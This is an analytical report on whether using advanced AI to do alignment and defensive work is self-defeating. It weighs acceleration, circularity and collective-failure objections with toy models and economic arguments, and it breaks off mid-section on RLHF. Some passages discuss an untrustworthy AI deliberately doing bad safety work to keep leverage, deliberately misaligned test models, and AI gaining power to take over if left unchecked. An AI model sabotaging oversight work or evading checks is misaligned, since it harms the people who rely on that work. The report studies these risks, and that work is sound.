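# Is it self-defeating to use advanced AI to reduce the risks of advanced AI?

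## What does it mean to use AI against AI risk, and how could that defeat itself?

Using AI against AI risk means giving AI systems a large share of the work of keeping AI safe. Supporters want AI models to research how to make later models trustworthy, repair weaknesses in the world's software, speed up the response to new diseases, and help companies and governments agree on limits. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this "AI for AI safety" in an essay of that name. He means strategies that give future AI labour a central role in alignment research, without waiting for human researchers to make radical progress first. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. "AI for AI safety" can be stretched a little to include AI that defends against human attackers or assists in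 government.

Three dangers motivate the strategy. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims nobody intended and people can no longer stop it. The second is misuse, as when a hacker uses a model to attack a power grid. The third is racing, in which companies or countries that fear falling behind take risks they would otherwise avoid. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind divide the risks in much the same way in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches highly skilled adults across most mental work.) The researchers separate misuse from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. They add mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing the consequences, and structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations or AI systems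 and which no single party could have prevented by acting differently. Racing is a structural risk, a category the paper leaves aside because such risks often need new norms or institutions, which one developer can hardly supply.

### Three uses

Carlsmith thinks the most important use of AI against AI risk is alignment research. AI already does some of this work by grading other models' answers during training, labelling parts of neural networks for researchers who study how the networks work, and reading other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Carlsmith expects later systems to run the whole research cycle, from proposing and criticising ideas to choosing experiments and interpreting results.

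A second use is defending society at large. Ajeya Cotra, who led grants for technical AI safety at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024, described it in a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. AI systems that are good at finding flaws in critical software could also patch them before attackers reach them. Others could speed up the detection of new pathogens and the development of treatments. Cotra does not expect AI to do everything. She would start stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment now, because stockpiles take a long time to build and AI may be able to help design a pathogen well before it can help run a factory.

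AI could also help people govern AI. Carlsmith's examples include forecasting what a new system will do, finding deals that rival developers would both accept, and designing ways for each to check that the other keeps its word. Cotra hopes that AI tools might search a vast range of possible policies for ones that many people like. Carlsmith also mentions that AI could help enforce limits by military means, but calls that one of the scariest applications.

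### Two feedback loops and three security factors

Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* offers a deliberately simple model of how this is supposed to lead to safety. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The developer's task is to keep its frontier within its safety range.

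Carlsmith names three abilities, which he calls security factors, that determine whether a developer or a civilisation manages this. Safety progress is the ability to widen the range, through better control over what AI systems want, tighter limits on what they can do, or a world that is harder to attack. Risk evaluation is the ability to locate the frontier and the range, and to forecast where the next step will put them. Capability restraint is the ability to slow down or stop when the next step would leave the range. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat-lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

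AI labour enters the model through two feedback loops. In the capabilities feedback loop, AI systems help develop more capable systems, which then do that research better. Carlsmith finds this loop frightening because it could push the frontier out of the safety range very fast. In the safety feedback loop, people use safe AI systems to strengthen the three security factors, which makes the next, more capable systems safe to use as well. The strategy succeeds if the safety loop outpaces the capabilities loop, or if it improves risk evaluation and restraint enough to hold the capabilities loop back.

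When developers stop making AI more capable, safety researchers get no better AI to work with either, and the safety loop stalls. But safety could also fall behind if people refuse to use AI for it. If thousands of tireless AI researchers work on capabilities and only humans work on alignment, Carlsmith expects the frontier to leave the safety range quickly, unless alignment turns out to be easy or the world accepts a great deal of restraint.

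In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, one reader objected that the model treats the frontier and the safety range as separate, when most things people do will move both. Carlsmith agreed that they are not independent but kept the model for its simplicity. That is reasonable for a toy model, but the objection is important because a better method for getting AI to do careful research is likely to help whoever uses it, for any kind of research. The model also begins with a single developer. With several, each has its own frontier and safety range, and one developer's caution does not stop the others.

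### From a proposal to the standard plan

The idea took its present form in March 2022, when Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike suggested that people might never solve the whole alignment problem unaided, and might not need to if they could build an AI system just aligned enough, and just capable enough, to speed up research on aligning its successors. He thought people could often recognise a good idea more easily than they could think of one, so a model might produce a hundred proposals for experts to sift. Alignment research was short of talented people, and such a system would let an organisation make more progress by using more computing power.

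OpenAI adopted the goal in July 2023, when its *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it at enormous scale to align systems far more capable than humans. OpenAI gave the project four years and 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team would use AI to help evaluate other AI, automate the search for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some models to be misaligned to test whether its methods caught them. The goal persisted after OpenAI disbanded the team.

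Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people will find it hard to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so they will need AI to help. They also think automated research could plausibly speed up AI development so much that people have very little calendar time to notice problems, in which case AI may have to do more of the safety work. Building an automated safety researcher is not their main goal, though they say their approach could serve it. In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic similarly expects that if adequate safeguards exist for the most powerful systems, it will probably be because AI sped up safety research beforehand.

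In 2026 Cotra said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to rely increasingly on AI for safety as it improved, though some were more explicit than others about expecting a short critical period. She admitted that the plan can sound crazy, since it uses the source of a problem to solve it, but pointed out that people have done this before. Cars made drive-by shootings possible, but police could use cars too, and computers let people break into other computers but also let defenders watch for intrusions and search for weaknesses automatically. People imagining a future technology tend to picture its harms vividly and miss the responses it will allow.

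The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks the strategy is absurd on its face, but it is weaker as a forecast, for a reason Cotra herself gives. Cars did not rapidly accelerate every other technology, and society had decades to adapt to them. With AI, she imagines a window of perhaps twelve months, or perhaps two years or six, between when AI can do most AI research and when, in her words, "everything goes totally crazy". The plan works only if people can see this window coming and it lasts at least six months or so. If AI went from useful to overwhelmingly powerful in days or weeks, there would be no time to use it. There might also be no time if the first automated researchers were brilliant at improving AI but poor at everything else. Cotra supports the strategy, but she would much rather stretch those twelve months into ten or twenty years.

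### What would count as self-defeat

A plan to reduce a danger is self-defeating if it leaves people in more danger than they would have been in without it, so a plan can be dangerous without being self-defeating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 30% if nobody uses AI for safety work and 20% if developers do. Using AI is then risky, because it may well fail, and insufficient, because a 20% chance of catastrophe is intolerable and something else has to reduce it. But it is not self-defeating, because it lowers the risk, though it would be if the numbers were reversed. Much of the disagreement about the strategy is about what would happen without it.

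The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea of self-defeat its most careful treatment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He was writing about theories of rationality and morality, which give people aims, and did not discuss AI. This report extends his terms to a strategy for AI.

Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for a person if, when that person tries to achieve the aims it gives, those aims are on the whole worse achieved. He excludes cases in which the person is merely bad at pursuing them. A thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it, but often gets caught, has harmed his own interests, yet Parfit blames the thief rather than the theory that he should pursue those interests. Similarly, if a company announces that its models will work on safety and then puts nearly all of them on something else, it has not followed the strategy. Cotra thinks the plan would most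 likely fail this way. One might still object that a strategy is too hard for real companies to follow, which is a serious objection but a different one from saying that the strategy is self-defeating.

Critics of using AI for AI safety make three charges: acceleration, circularity and collective failure. They are best assessed separately because different evidence bears on each.

### Acceleration

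The acceleration objection is that the strategy brings danger forward by more than it adds protection. Leike recognized this problem in his original proposal. A system that speeds up alignment research might closely resemble one that speeds up AI research in general, because both kinds of research involve much of the same daily work, such as writing code, running experiments and reading results. He answered that machine-learning research would be automated anyway once models were capable enough, so building an alignment assistant would not change the overall pace.

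*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, an early and skeptical reply, grants that a tool could speed up capability research more than alignment research and still do good on balance. This would depend on how the alignment problem breaks down into parts, and the reply calls such a case hard to imagine. It also takes up a point from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit long pessimistic about alignment, that some necessary parts of alignment research may be very hard to speed up in calendar time, even if other parts go much faster. If one step needs five years of thought that nobody can hurry, alignment research will still take at least five years, even with a tool that finishes the rest in a month. The tool makes things worse if it also brings dangerous AI two years closer.

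One of Carlsmith's worries is a less technical version of this problem, in which talk of using AI for safety gives cover to people who simply want to build more powerful AI. A developer can always say that the next model will help with alignment, and that may be true.

Using AI to reduce AI risk is self-defeating only if it actually speeds up AI and provides too little protection to make up for it. If the strategy brings a dangerous system forward by a year but brings the knowledge needed to handle it forward by three, people are better off. If the dangerous system would have arrived on the same day anyway, as Leike supposed, any protection is a gain.

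### Circularity

The circularity charge is that AI cannot help with the problem until somebody has solved it. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Connor Leahy and co-authors wrote in 2024 that the strategy has an "ordering error" because people must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively, and the plan includes no explanation of how they will do so. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further, holding as of early 2024 that humanity should not attempt alignment at all at its present level of ability, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence.

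Cotra told Rob Wiblin, who had suggested otherwise in their interview, that this problem extends beyond alignment research, where people ask a possibly untrustworthy system to make systems trustworthy. An AI system that wanted to keep the option of threatening people with a biological weapon would have a reason to do bad work on defences against biological weapons. It would have a similar reason to do bad work on anything that helped people think more clearly, since they might then notice what it was doing.

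Circularity alone would make the strategy useless, but not self-defeating. The harm starts when people act as though the strategy works. As Cotra describes it, they could either check everything the AI systems do, and lose much of the speed that made the systems attractive, or stop checking, and give the systems the power to take over. They might also neglect restraint, or the slower human research that they turn out to need.

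The charge of self-defeat is strongest if alignment is all or nothing. Leike's proposal assumed that a system could be aligned enough to be useful while falling well short of what anyone would want from a superintelligence. Cotra is also fairly optimistic that people can get useful work from early systems they do not fully trust. Much therefore depends on whether there is a period when AI is already very useful but not yet uncontrollable.

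### Collective failure

Even if every developer competently uses AI in the way that is best given what the others are doing, all of them might end up worse off than if none had done so. This is the charge of collective failure. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when it is certain that, if everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives each of them will be achieved less well than if nobody had followed it.

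His model is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Police question two prisoners separately. If both confess, each gets ten years, and if both stay silent, each gets two. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets twelve. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve ten years instead of two.

Two AI developers could be in the same position. Each can press ahead, relying on its own AI to keep the results safe, or hold back. Each may correctly reason that if the other presses ahead, it should too, because it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Both then press ahead, and both face more danger than if they had both held back.

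Parfit did not think that cases like this refute the theory that each person should pursue his own interests, because the theory is about what each person should do and includes no claim that people will do well together by following it. This defence is harder to make for a safety strategy, because its supporters offer it as a way to protect everyone, and a strategy that fails collectively does not do that.

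Parfit also shows that a theory cannot be directly collectively self-defeating if it gives everyone one common aim. When people's acts together produce the best outcome by that aim, none of them could have done better by acting differently, so all of them were following the theory. So if every developer cared only about avoiding catastrophe, they could not fail collectively in this strict sense. Such failure requires developers who also want different things, such as to be first or to see their own country lead, a condition that is easily met.

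AI development may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma, though people often assume it is. Parfit doubted that even the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union was one, because each side could see much of what the other deployed, and each choice might influence the next. Carlsmith, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, gives another reason for doubt in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Suppose you expect a 50% chance of extinction if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If your rival is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. But if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and leading the world that survives may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, and both cooperation and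 racing are stable.

Which game a country or company is in depends on how much it dislikes the thought of its rival winning. Carlsmith does not put numbers on this, but suppose a surviving world that you lead is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and the world that follows mutual restraint is worth halfway between a world you lead and one your rival leads. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth more than that if you value a world led by your rival at more than about 0.11. Below that figure, you would rush whatever your rival does, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. On these assumptions, restraint is irrational for a government only if it thinks its rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction. Some officials may think so. Others may not believe in the risk of extinction at all, and Carlsmith points out that they would rush regardless and would not even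 want an agreement.

In Parfit's terms, a stag hunt is a milder failing than a Prisoner's Dilemma. He noted that even people with a single common aim can settle on a poor outcome when a better one was possible, because each does what is best given what the others do. In such cases, he says, the theory merely fails to direct people towards the best outcome, rather than directing them away from it. Credible evidence that the other side will hold back can be enough to resolve a stag hunt, but it is not enough in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, for which Parfit gives more demanding solutions: making the harmful choice impossible, attaching penalties or rewards that change which choice is better, or finding people who will keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit them.

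## When would AI help reduce the danger, and when would it only bring it sooner?

The acceleration objection is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose 100 safety researchers have ten years before dangerous AI arrives, enough time for 1,000 person-years of work. If making the AI safe takes 1,500, they will fail.

Suppose everyone gets AI assistants that multiply the speed of capability research by c and the speed of safety research by s. Dangerous AI then arrives after 10/c years, and each year the 100 safety researchers do as much work as 100 × s unaided people. They therefore finish the equivalent of 1,000 × s/c unaided person-years of work before it arrives.

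If c is 5, dangerous AI arrives in two years instead of ten. If s is 10, the researchers do 2,000 person-years of work in that time, which is enough. If s is 5, they do 1,000, the same as they would have done in ten years without AI. If s is 2, they do only 400, which is less than half of what they would have done without AI, even though AI has doubled each researcher's output.

In this example, s/c must be at least 1.5 for people to succeed. Between 1 and 1.5, using AI leaves them better off but not enough to succeed. Below 1, it leaves them worse off than if nobody had used it.

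### Who causes the acceleration?

A single developer usually cannot stop the others from using AI. Suppose rivals race ahead and make c equal to 5 whatever that developer does. If its safety researchers refuse AI, they get two years at their old speed, or 200 person-years of work. If they use AI at s = 2, they get 400. Each developer is therefore right to use AI, although all of them would have been better off, with 1,000 person-years, if nobody had. Parfit described this kind of collective failure.

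It may seem pointless to compare 200, 400 and 1,000 when the job takes 1,500. It would be, if anybody knew how much the job takes. Nobody does, so extra work improves the odds. Suppose the true requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 3,000 person-years:

| Case | c | s | Person-years done in time | Chance that this is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 33% |
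| AI helps safety research most | 5 | 10 | 2,000 | 67% |
| AI helps both equally | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 33% |
| AI helps capability research most | 5 | 2 | 400 | 13% |
| Rivals use AI, safety researchers refuse | 5 | 1 | 200 | 7% |

More generally, using AI helps if s is greater than the factor by which the decision to use it raises c. If the decision raises c from 1 to 5, s has to be more than 5. If rivals would have raised c to 4 anyway, and this developer joining in raises it to 5, s only has to be more than 1.25. So two people who agree on every measured speed-up could still disagree about whether a developer should use AI, because they expect different things to happen if it doesn't.

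Developers have an obvious motive to believe that their rivals determine c, but they may be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that speeds up raises c both through its own work and through its rivals' response.

### When the help arrives

The example also assumes that AI speeds up both kinds of research from the first day. Carlsmith worries that AI will gain the abilities needed for safety research much later than those needed for capability research. If the safety researchers in the best case above (c = 5, s = 10) have to wait a year for useful AI assistants, they do 100 person-years of work in the first year and 1,000 in the second. The total is 1,100 instead of 2,000, so a plan that had a comfortable margin now fails.

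Late help also makes a late pause valuable. If c and s are both 5, the researchers end up with 1,000 person-years, 500 fewer than they need. Pausing capability research for one year while the assistants keep working on safety would add the missing 500. A year's pause before the assistants existed would have added only 100. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for saving restraint until AI is very useful for safety but cannot yet overpower people, though he is not sure of it. Early attempts at restraint might make later ones easier by giving people practice and building the necessary institutions, and he thinks anyone who races toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment deserves suspicion.

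### Work that nobody can share out

Person-years are a misleading unit if some of the work has to happen in sequence. Soares gives a toy example in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four sequences of 25 years each, and adding people to a sequence doesn't shorten it.

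In Soares's example, part of the work is a chain of steps that takes 25 years, so if AGI is 26 years away, there is one year to spare. Now suppose a research programme would complete all 900 person-years of work that can be shared, but bring AGI two years closer. This would be fatal because 24 years is not enough to finish the chain, even though the programme does nine-tenths of the work and would usually be judged well worth doing.

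Soares aims this at researchers who defend their work by saying that it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks they are mostly using up irreplaceable time to get work done that a later crowd of researchers could do. In his view, observing how current systems behave is closer to the kind of work a crowd can do, while developing a theory of how minds pursue goals is closer to the kind that needs time. He points out that sciences have often built on subtly wrong concepts until a new generation found better ones, and he doubts that a field could go through several such rounds in five years, however many people joined it.

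Most of the disagreement here is about how much of alignment is like that. Soares's numbers are only illustrative, but his example shows that s has two parts. Adding researchers speeds up the work that can be shared, but the chains take less time only if the researchers themselves work faster. With c = 5, his 26 years become 5.2, so each chain would have to go nearly five times as fast, which even a million AI researchers working at human speed would not achieve.

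But AI systems may work faster than people. In an online debate with a co-author of *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's statement of its case, a supporter of using AI for safety guessed that the first systems to surpass top human experts at such research might run about fifty times as fast as people. At that speed, a 25-year chain would take six months. The speed helps most if the chain consists of thinking, and less if it consists of experiments that each take weeks of computing time or if people have to understand and check every link before the next one starts.

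### Dangers that grow with time and dangers that come with a step

In the examples so far, all the danger arrives on one day, but some dangers are spread over time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two cases in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* summarises the distinction. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent in it, like the risk of an asteroid strike. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. Someone crossing a field under fire faces a state risk and should run. Running doesn't reduce the step risk of crossing a minefield, so it might be better to stop and look for a map.

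Delay adds to the danger when people face a state risk, but when they face a step risk, its value depends on how they use the time.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, meaning a one-time risk, and weighs it against the other dangers humanity faces in the meantime. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, a year's delay reduces the total risk unless other dangers add more than about one percentage point that year. Natural disasters add far less, since the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimate McAleese uses, puts their combined existential risk at about 1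 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% a year. Only dangers that people create, such as engineered pathogens, could be large enough to justify building superintelligence sooner.

The one point a year is a guess, as McAleese says. But supporters of speed sometimes miss that useful AI makes delay more valuable. If AI made alignment research five times as fast, a year's delay would gain about five points instead of one, as long as the work could continue during the delay.

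### The economists' case for speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged. They begin with a model in which the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year, depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through every level of technology on its way up. The total risk is therefore the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

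X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, and Ȧ is the speed of progress. The chance of surviving is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative hazard. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the cumulative hazard from those levels. If progress stops while the hazard rate is above zero, the risk keeps accumulating. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches 63% after a thousand years and keeps rising towards certainty.

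Faster growth only helps if the danger eventually passes, since otherwise there is no safer period to reach sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it could pass because safety is a luxury good. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government gives up a growing share of consumption to reduce risk. In their model, the hazard rate first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period forward. The effect is modest in their worked example, where leaping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to about 65.7%.

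The argument depends on every technology speeding up together, including the protective ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger grows with technology, but safety measures improve on their own schedule, however fast technology grows. In one version, humanity has about a 14% chance of survival if technology grows roughly as the square root of time, and no chance if it grows as time to the power of 1.5. This is the problem of a low s/c again, and it is the case that critics of AI acceleration have in mind. An argument for speeding up everything equally has little bearing on whether to speed up AI research in particular.

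The stronger version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that governments respond to danger as they should. They admit that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which AI runs the world and does nothing to mitigate existential risk. In that model, faster growth raises the hazard rate.

The argument for speed also weakens if the danger comes from steps. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call ζ (zeta). Going faster makes each year more dangerous but leaves fewer years at each level of technology, so the total risk varies with speed to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, as with the mines. If ζ is 2, perhaps because people make more mistakes when they do many dangerous things at once, doubling the speed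 doubles the total risk. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total risk by about 29%. A government that responds well can shift these results in favour of speed, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the effect of speed on step risks remains ambiguous.

The economist Charles Jones's work does not support the claim that speed lowers risk, though people sometimes cite it for that claim. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress for the sake of economic growth and when it should stop. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, his model amounts to the case in which ζ is 1. In that case, the risk depends on how far people advance technology, not how fast, and it can be best to stop permanently at some level.

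Even for technology in general, the case for speed has limits. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may well be high. This is a strong argument against stagnation, but it also implies that growing faster than that rate would increase the risk.

### When AI brings both kinds of danger

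AI probably involves both state risk, because a model in use has new chances every day to act against its developers' intentions, and step risk, because the results of training a stronger model are uncertain. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes both in a model of the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. Slowing down by itself leaves the step risk unchanged and adds months of state risk, so it helps only if safety research uses the extra months to make everything that follows less dangerous.

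In Gan's scenario, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and ends in catastrophe with a probability of 75%, a figure Gan takes from an example by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. If a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the usual course of development, with no milestone more than a year late, the risk falls to 8%. A company can also raise s without changing c. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that moving computing power from paying customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability.

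These figures follow from assumptions, the most important being how much protection a month of safety research provides. Gan points out that nobody has measured this. If a month provides very little, even a long delay achieves very little, and so does AI assistance unless it increases the protection each month provides.

Another argument for speed doesn't rely on reducing the danger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Bostrom finds that for people now alive, who stand to gain longer and better lives, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and that the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. But Bostrom leaves aside which timing would minimise existential risk. Accepting the danger can be reasonable,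 as it can be for the surgery patient, but a strategy offered as a way to reduce the danger has to be judged by whether it does so.

### Is there a safety feedback loop?

Carlsmith hopes that safety work will build on itself as capability work does. The co-author of *The Problem* who took part in the debate about AI researchers denies that the two feedback loops are comparable. They see no reason to think that AI will help safety research more than capability research, or that much less safety work remains to be done, and they think the industry's incentives are hard to change. They expect each advance in AI to widen the gap between capability and safety, so safety is likely to catch up only if AI progress is deliberately halted or stalls. They worry that people have already lost many of the technical means of changing course, and that more capable AI will not restore them at any pace, so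 their argument doesn't rely on a sudden explosion of AI progress.

Safety research produces the knowledge that lets people use better AI safely, but somebody else's capability research has to supply that AI, so the safety loop cannot get ahead of the capability frontier. The capabilities loop has no such dependence on safety research and can run while everyone ignores safety.

In reply, the supporter in the debate guessed that if an AI company had well-aligned systems that surpassed human experts at safety research, just 20% of their labour might do in two months what 10,000 top experts would do in eight years. Safety could then get enough labour even with a much smaller share than capabilities, provided that the dangerous systems are at least months away. The co-author answered that this begs the question by assuming AI systems that are already aligned, which is the circularity charge and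 can't be answered by adding more labour.

Carlsmith had made a different argument before this exchange, that refusing to use AI for safety slows down only safety work. He concedes that automated alignment research may not work, but he would want strong reasons before giving up the most powerful tool available without seriously trying it.

Where others determine c, Carlsmith is right even if his critic is right about everything else. An s of 2 is well below a c of 5, but it still yields 400 person-years instead of 200. His argument is weaker where the strategy itself helps raise c, for example if a cautious developer builds a more powerful model than it otherwise would have in order to use it for safety work.

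The critic's preferred remedy also works better with AI labour. If governments could hold capability research to its old pace while safety researchers kept assistants that doubled their speed, the 100 researchers in the first example would still have ten years and would do 2,000 person-years of work. Assistants that were nearly useless in a race would then be enough, but only if people could trust their work and keep them from speeding up capability research too.

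## Can protective uses of AI be advanced without advancing AI as a whole?

Giving AI assistants to safety researchers while holding back capability research is an example of "differential technological development". Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) uses this term for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers posed by other technologies. Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential, and for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But people can affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, they could speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

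In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this into a principle for public policy. They model it on climate policy, because low-emission technologies reduce the harm done by older ones. Their summary of the paper describes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, like the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies protect people from it without changing it, as vaccines do. Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. In AI, a better alignment method would be a safety technology, and a tool that repairs software would be a defensive one. A substitute might be a type of AI that does the same work but is easier to inspect.

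The principle is useful only if people can tell in advance which technologies are protective. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, recalls that Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers then used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg expects the approach to work best for simple technologies that act directly on a problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. AI is extremely general-purpose, so the approach would probably work less well for it.

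Bostrom's paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because a superintelligence could shorten the time between the invention of dangerous nanotechnology and the arrival of defences. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people would now consider building it protective, and wonders whether opinion changed because people in 2002 worried more about nanotechnology than about AI. Even so, he finds it plausible that defence will eventually require superintelligence, though he calls this unsettling.

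### From defensive technology to defensive AI

*Beyond Defensive Technology* credits a related idea, defensive acceleration, to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin proposed it in 2023 under the name "d/acc", where the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants technologists to build protections, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software, that do not depend on a central authority. In 2002, by contrast, Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk. A camera network used to catch terrorists may also help a government find its critics, so Buterin's approach excludes some protections that Bostrom's would allow.

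*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt for the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea to AI under the name "differential AI development". It concentrates on accelerating helpful applications. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades, since companies will build most valuable tools soon after they become possible. But they think a determined effort could bring forward tools that the market neglects by weeks or months, and sometimes years.

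Forethought proposes four ways to advance protective uses of AI. People could design ways to grade models' work on a task and collect the data the models need for it, such as records of past mistakes for a tool that helps officials avoid new ones. They could improve scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a long task. They could persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for protective work. They could remove barriers to adoption by building good interfaces, earning users' trust and preparing institutions to use a tool as soon as it works.

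Anyone can start on most of this protective work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application usually requires agreement. Sandberg makes the same point about technology in general. A protective project goes ahead if one funder out of ten supports it, but a dangerous technology still gets built if one developer out of ten ignores a ban. Restraint can still be useful. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they wouldn't stop a determined burglar.

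### Why a few months could matter

Forethought argues that even a small speed-up could be crucial if it makes a remedy arrive before the danger it addresses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals get an AI tool for breaking into hospital computers three months before hospitals get one for repairing them, and that each month of exposure carries a 2% chance of disaster. Getting the repair tool four months earlier would remove the entire risk of about 6%. If the gap were two years, the same four months would cut the risk from about 38% to 33%.

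When the danger is steady, the benefit is nearly the same in both cases, so reversing the order has no special value. When attackers strike as soon as they can, cutting a two-year gap to 20 months would achieve almost nothing, while closing the three-month gap would prevent the disaster. Forethought's argument is therefore strongest for dangers that do most of their harm on arrival, before anyone can respond.

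A delay of a few months also matters because, if models improve quickly, a defender who is six months behind may be using a much weaker model than the attacker. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automating AI research could itself affect whether offensive capabilities arrive before the defences against them.

### When the remedy is made from the danger

Sandberg's clearest example of the strategy is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. A powerful quantum computer could break most of the older encryption that protects private data, but engineers can design and install the replacement before anyone builds such a computer.

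Much of AI safety cannot be advanced without advancing AI as a whole. For example, an automated alignment researcher has to be a capable researcher, and a model that can do research is also what sets off the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. In such cases, the dangerous capability has to come before the protection. Slowing that capability seems wise before it arrives, but afterwards it may only delay the protection.

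AI models improve by degrees, so protecting against a later model's dangers may need only an earlier model's abilities. The strategy would fail if AI arrived all at once. The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* raises the possibility that developers might need an AI at level *n* + 1 to work out how to align one at level *n*. Each alignment method would then arrive a generation too late, unless people could safely get honest work out of an AI they had not yet aligned.

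Sometimes the same AI ability both creates a risk and helps reduce it. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and developing abilities in a different order won't change that. Developers can still decide who gets the model first. Defenders can also prepare to use it on the day they receive it, by collecting test cases and arranging for software companies to install fixes quickly. Forethought's four means are well suited to this kind of preparation. They can shorten the delay between when AI could help and when it does, but they cannot provide a defence that needs a model that doesn't exist yet.

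### How safety research can advance capabilities

Capability spillover is progress in AI capabilities that is a side effect of safety or defensive work. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then rewards the AI for outputs that the second model rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, developed the method in 2017 for goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write as a formula.

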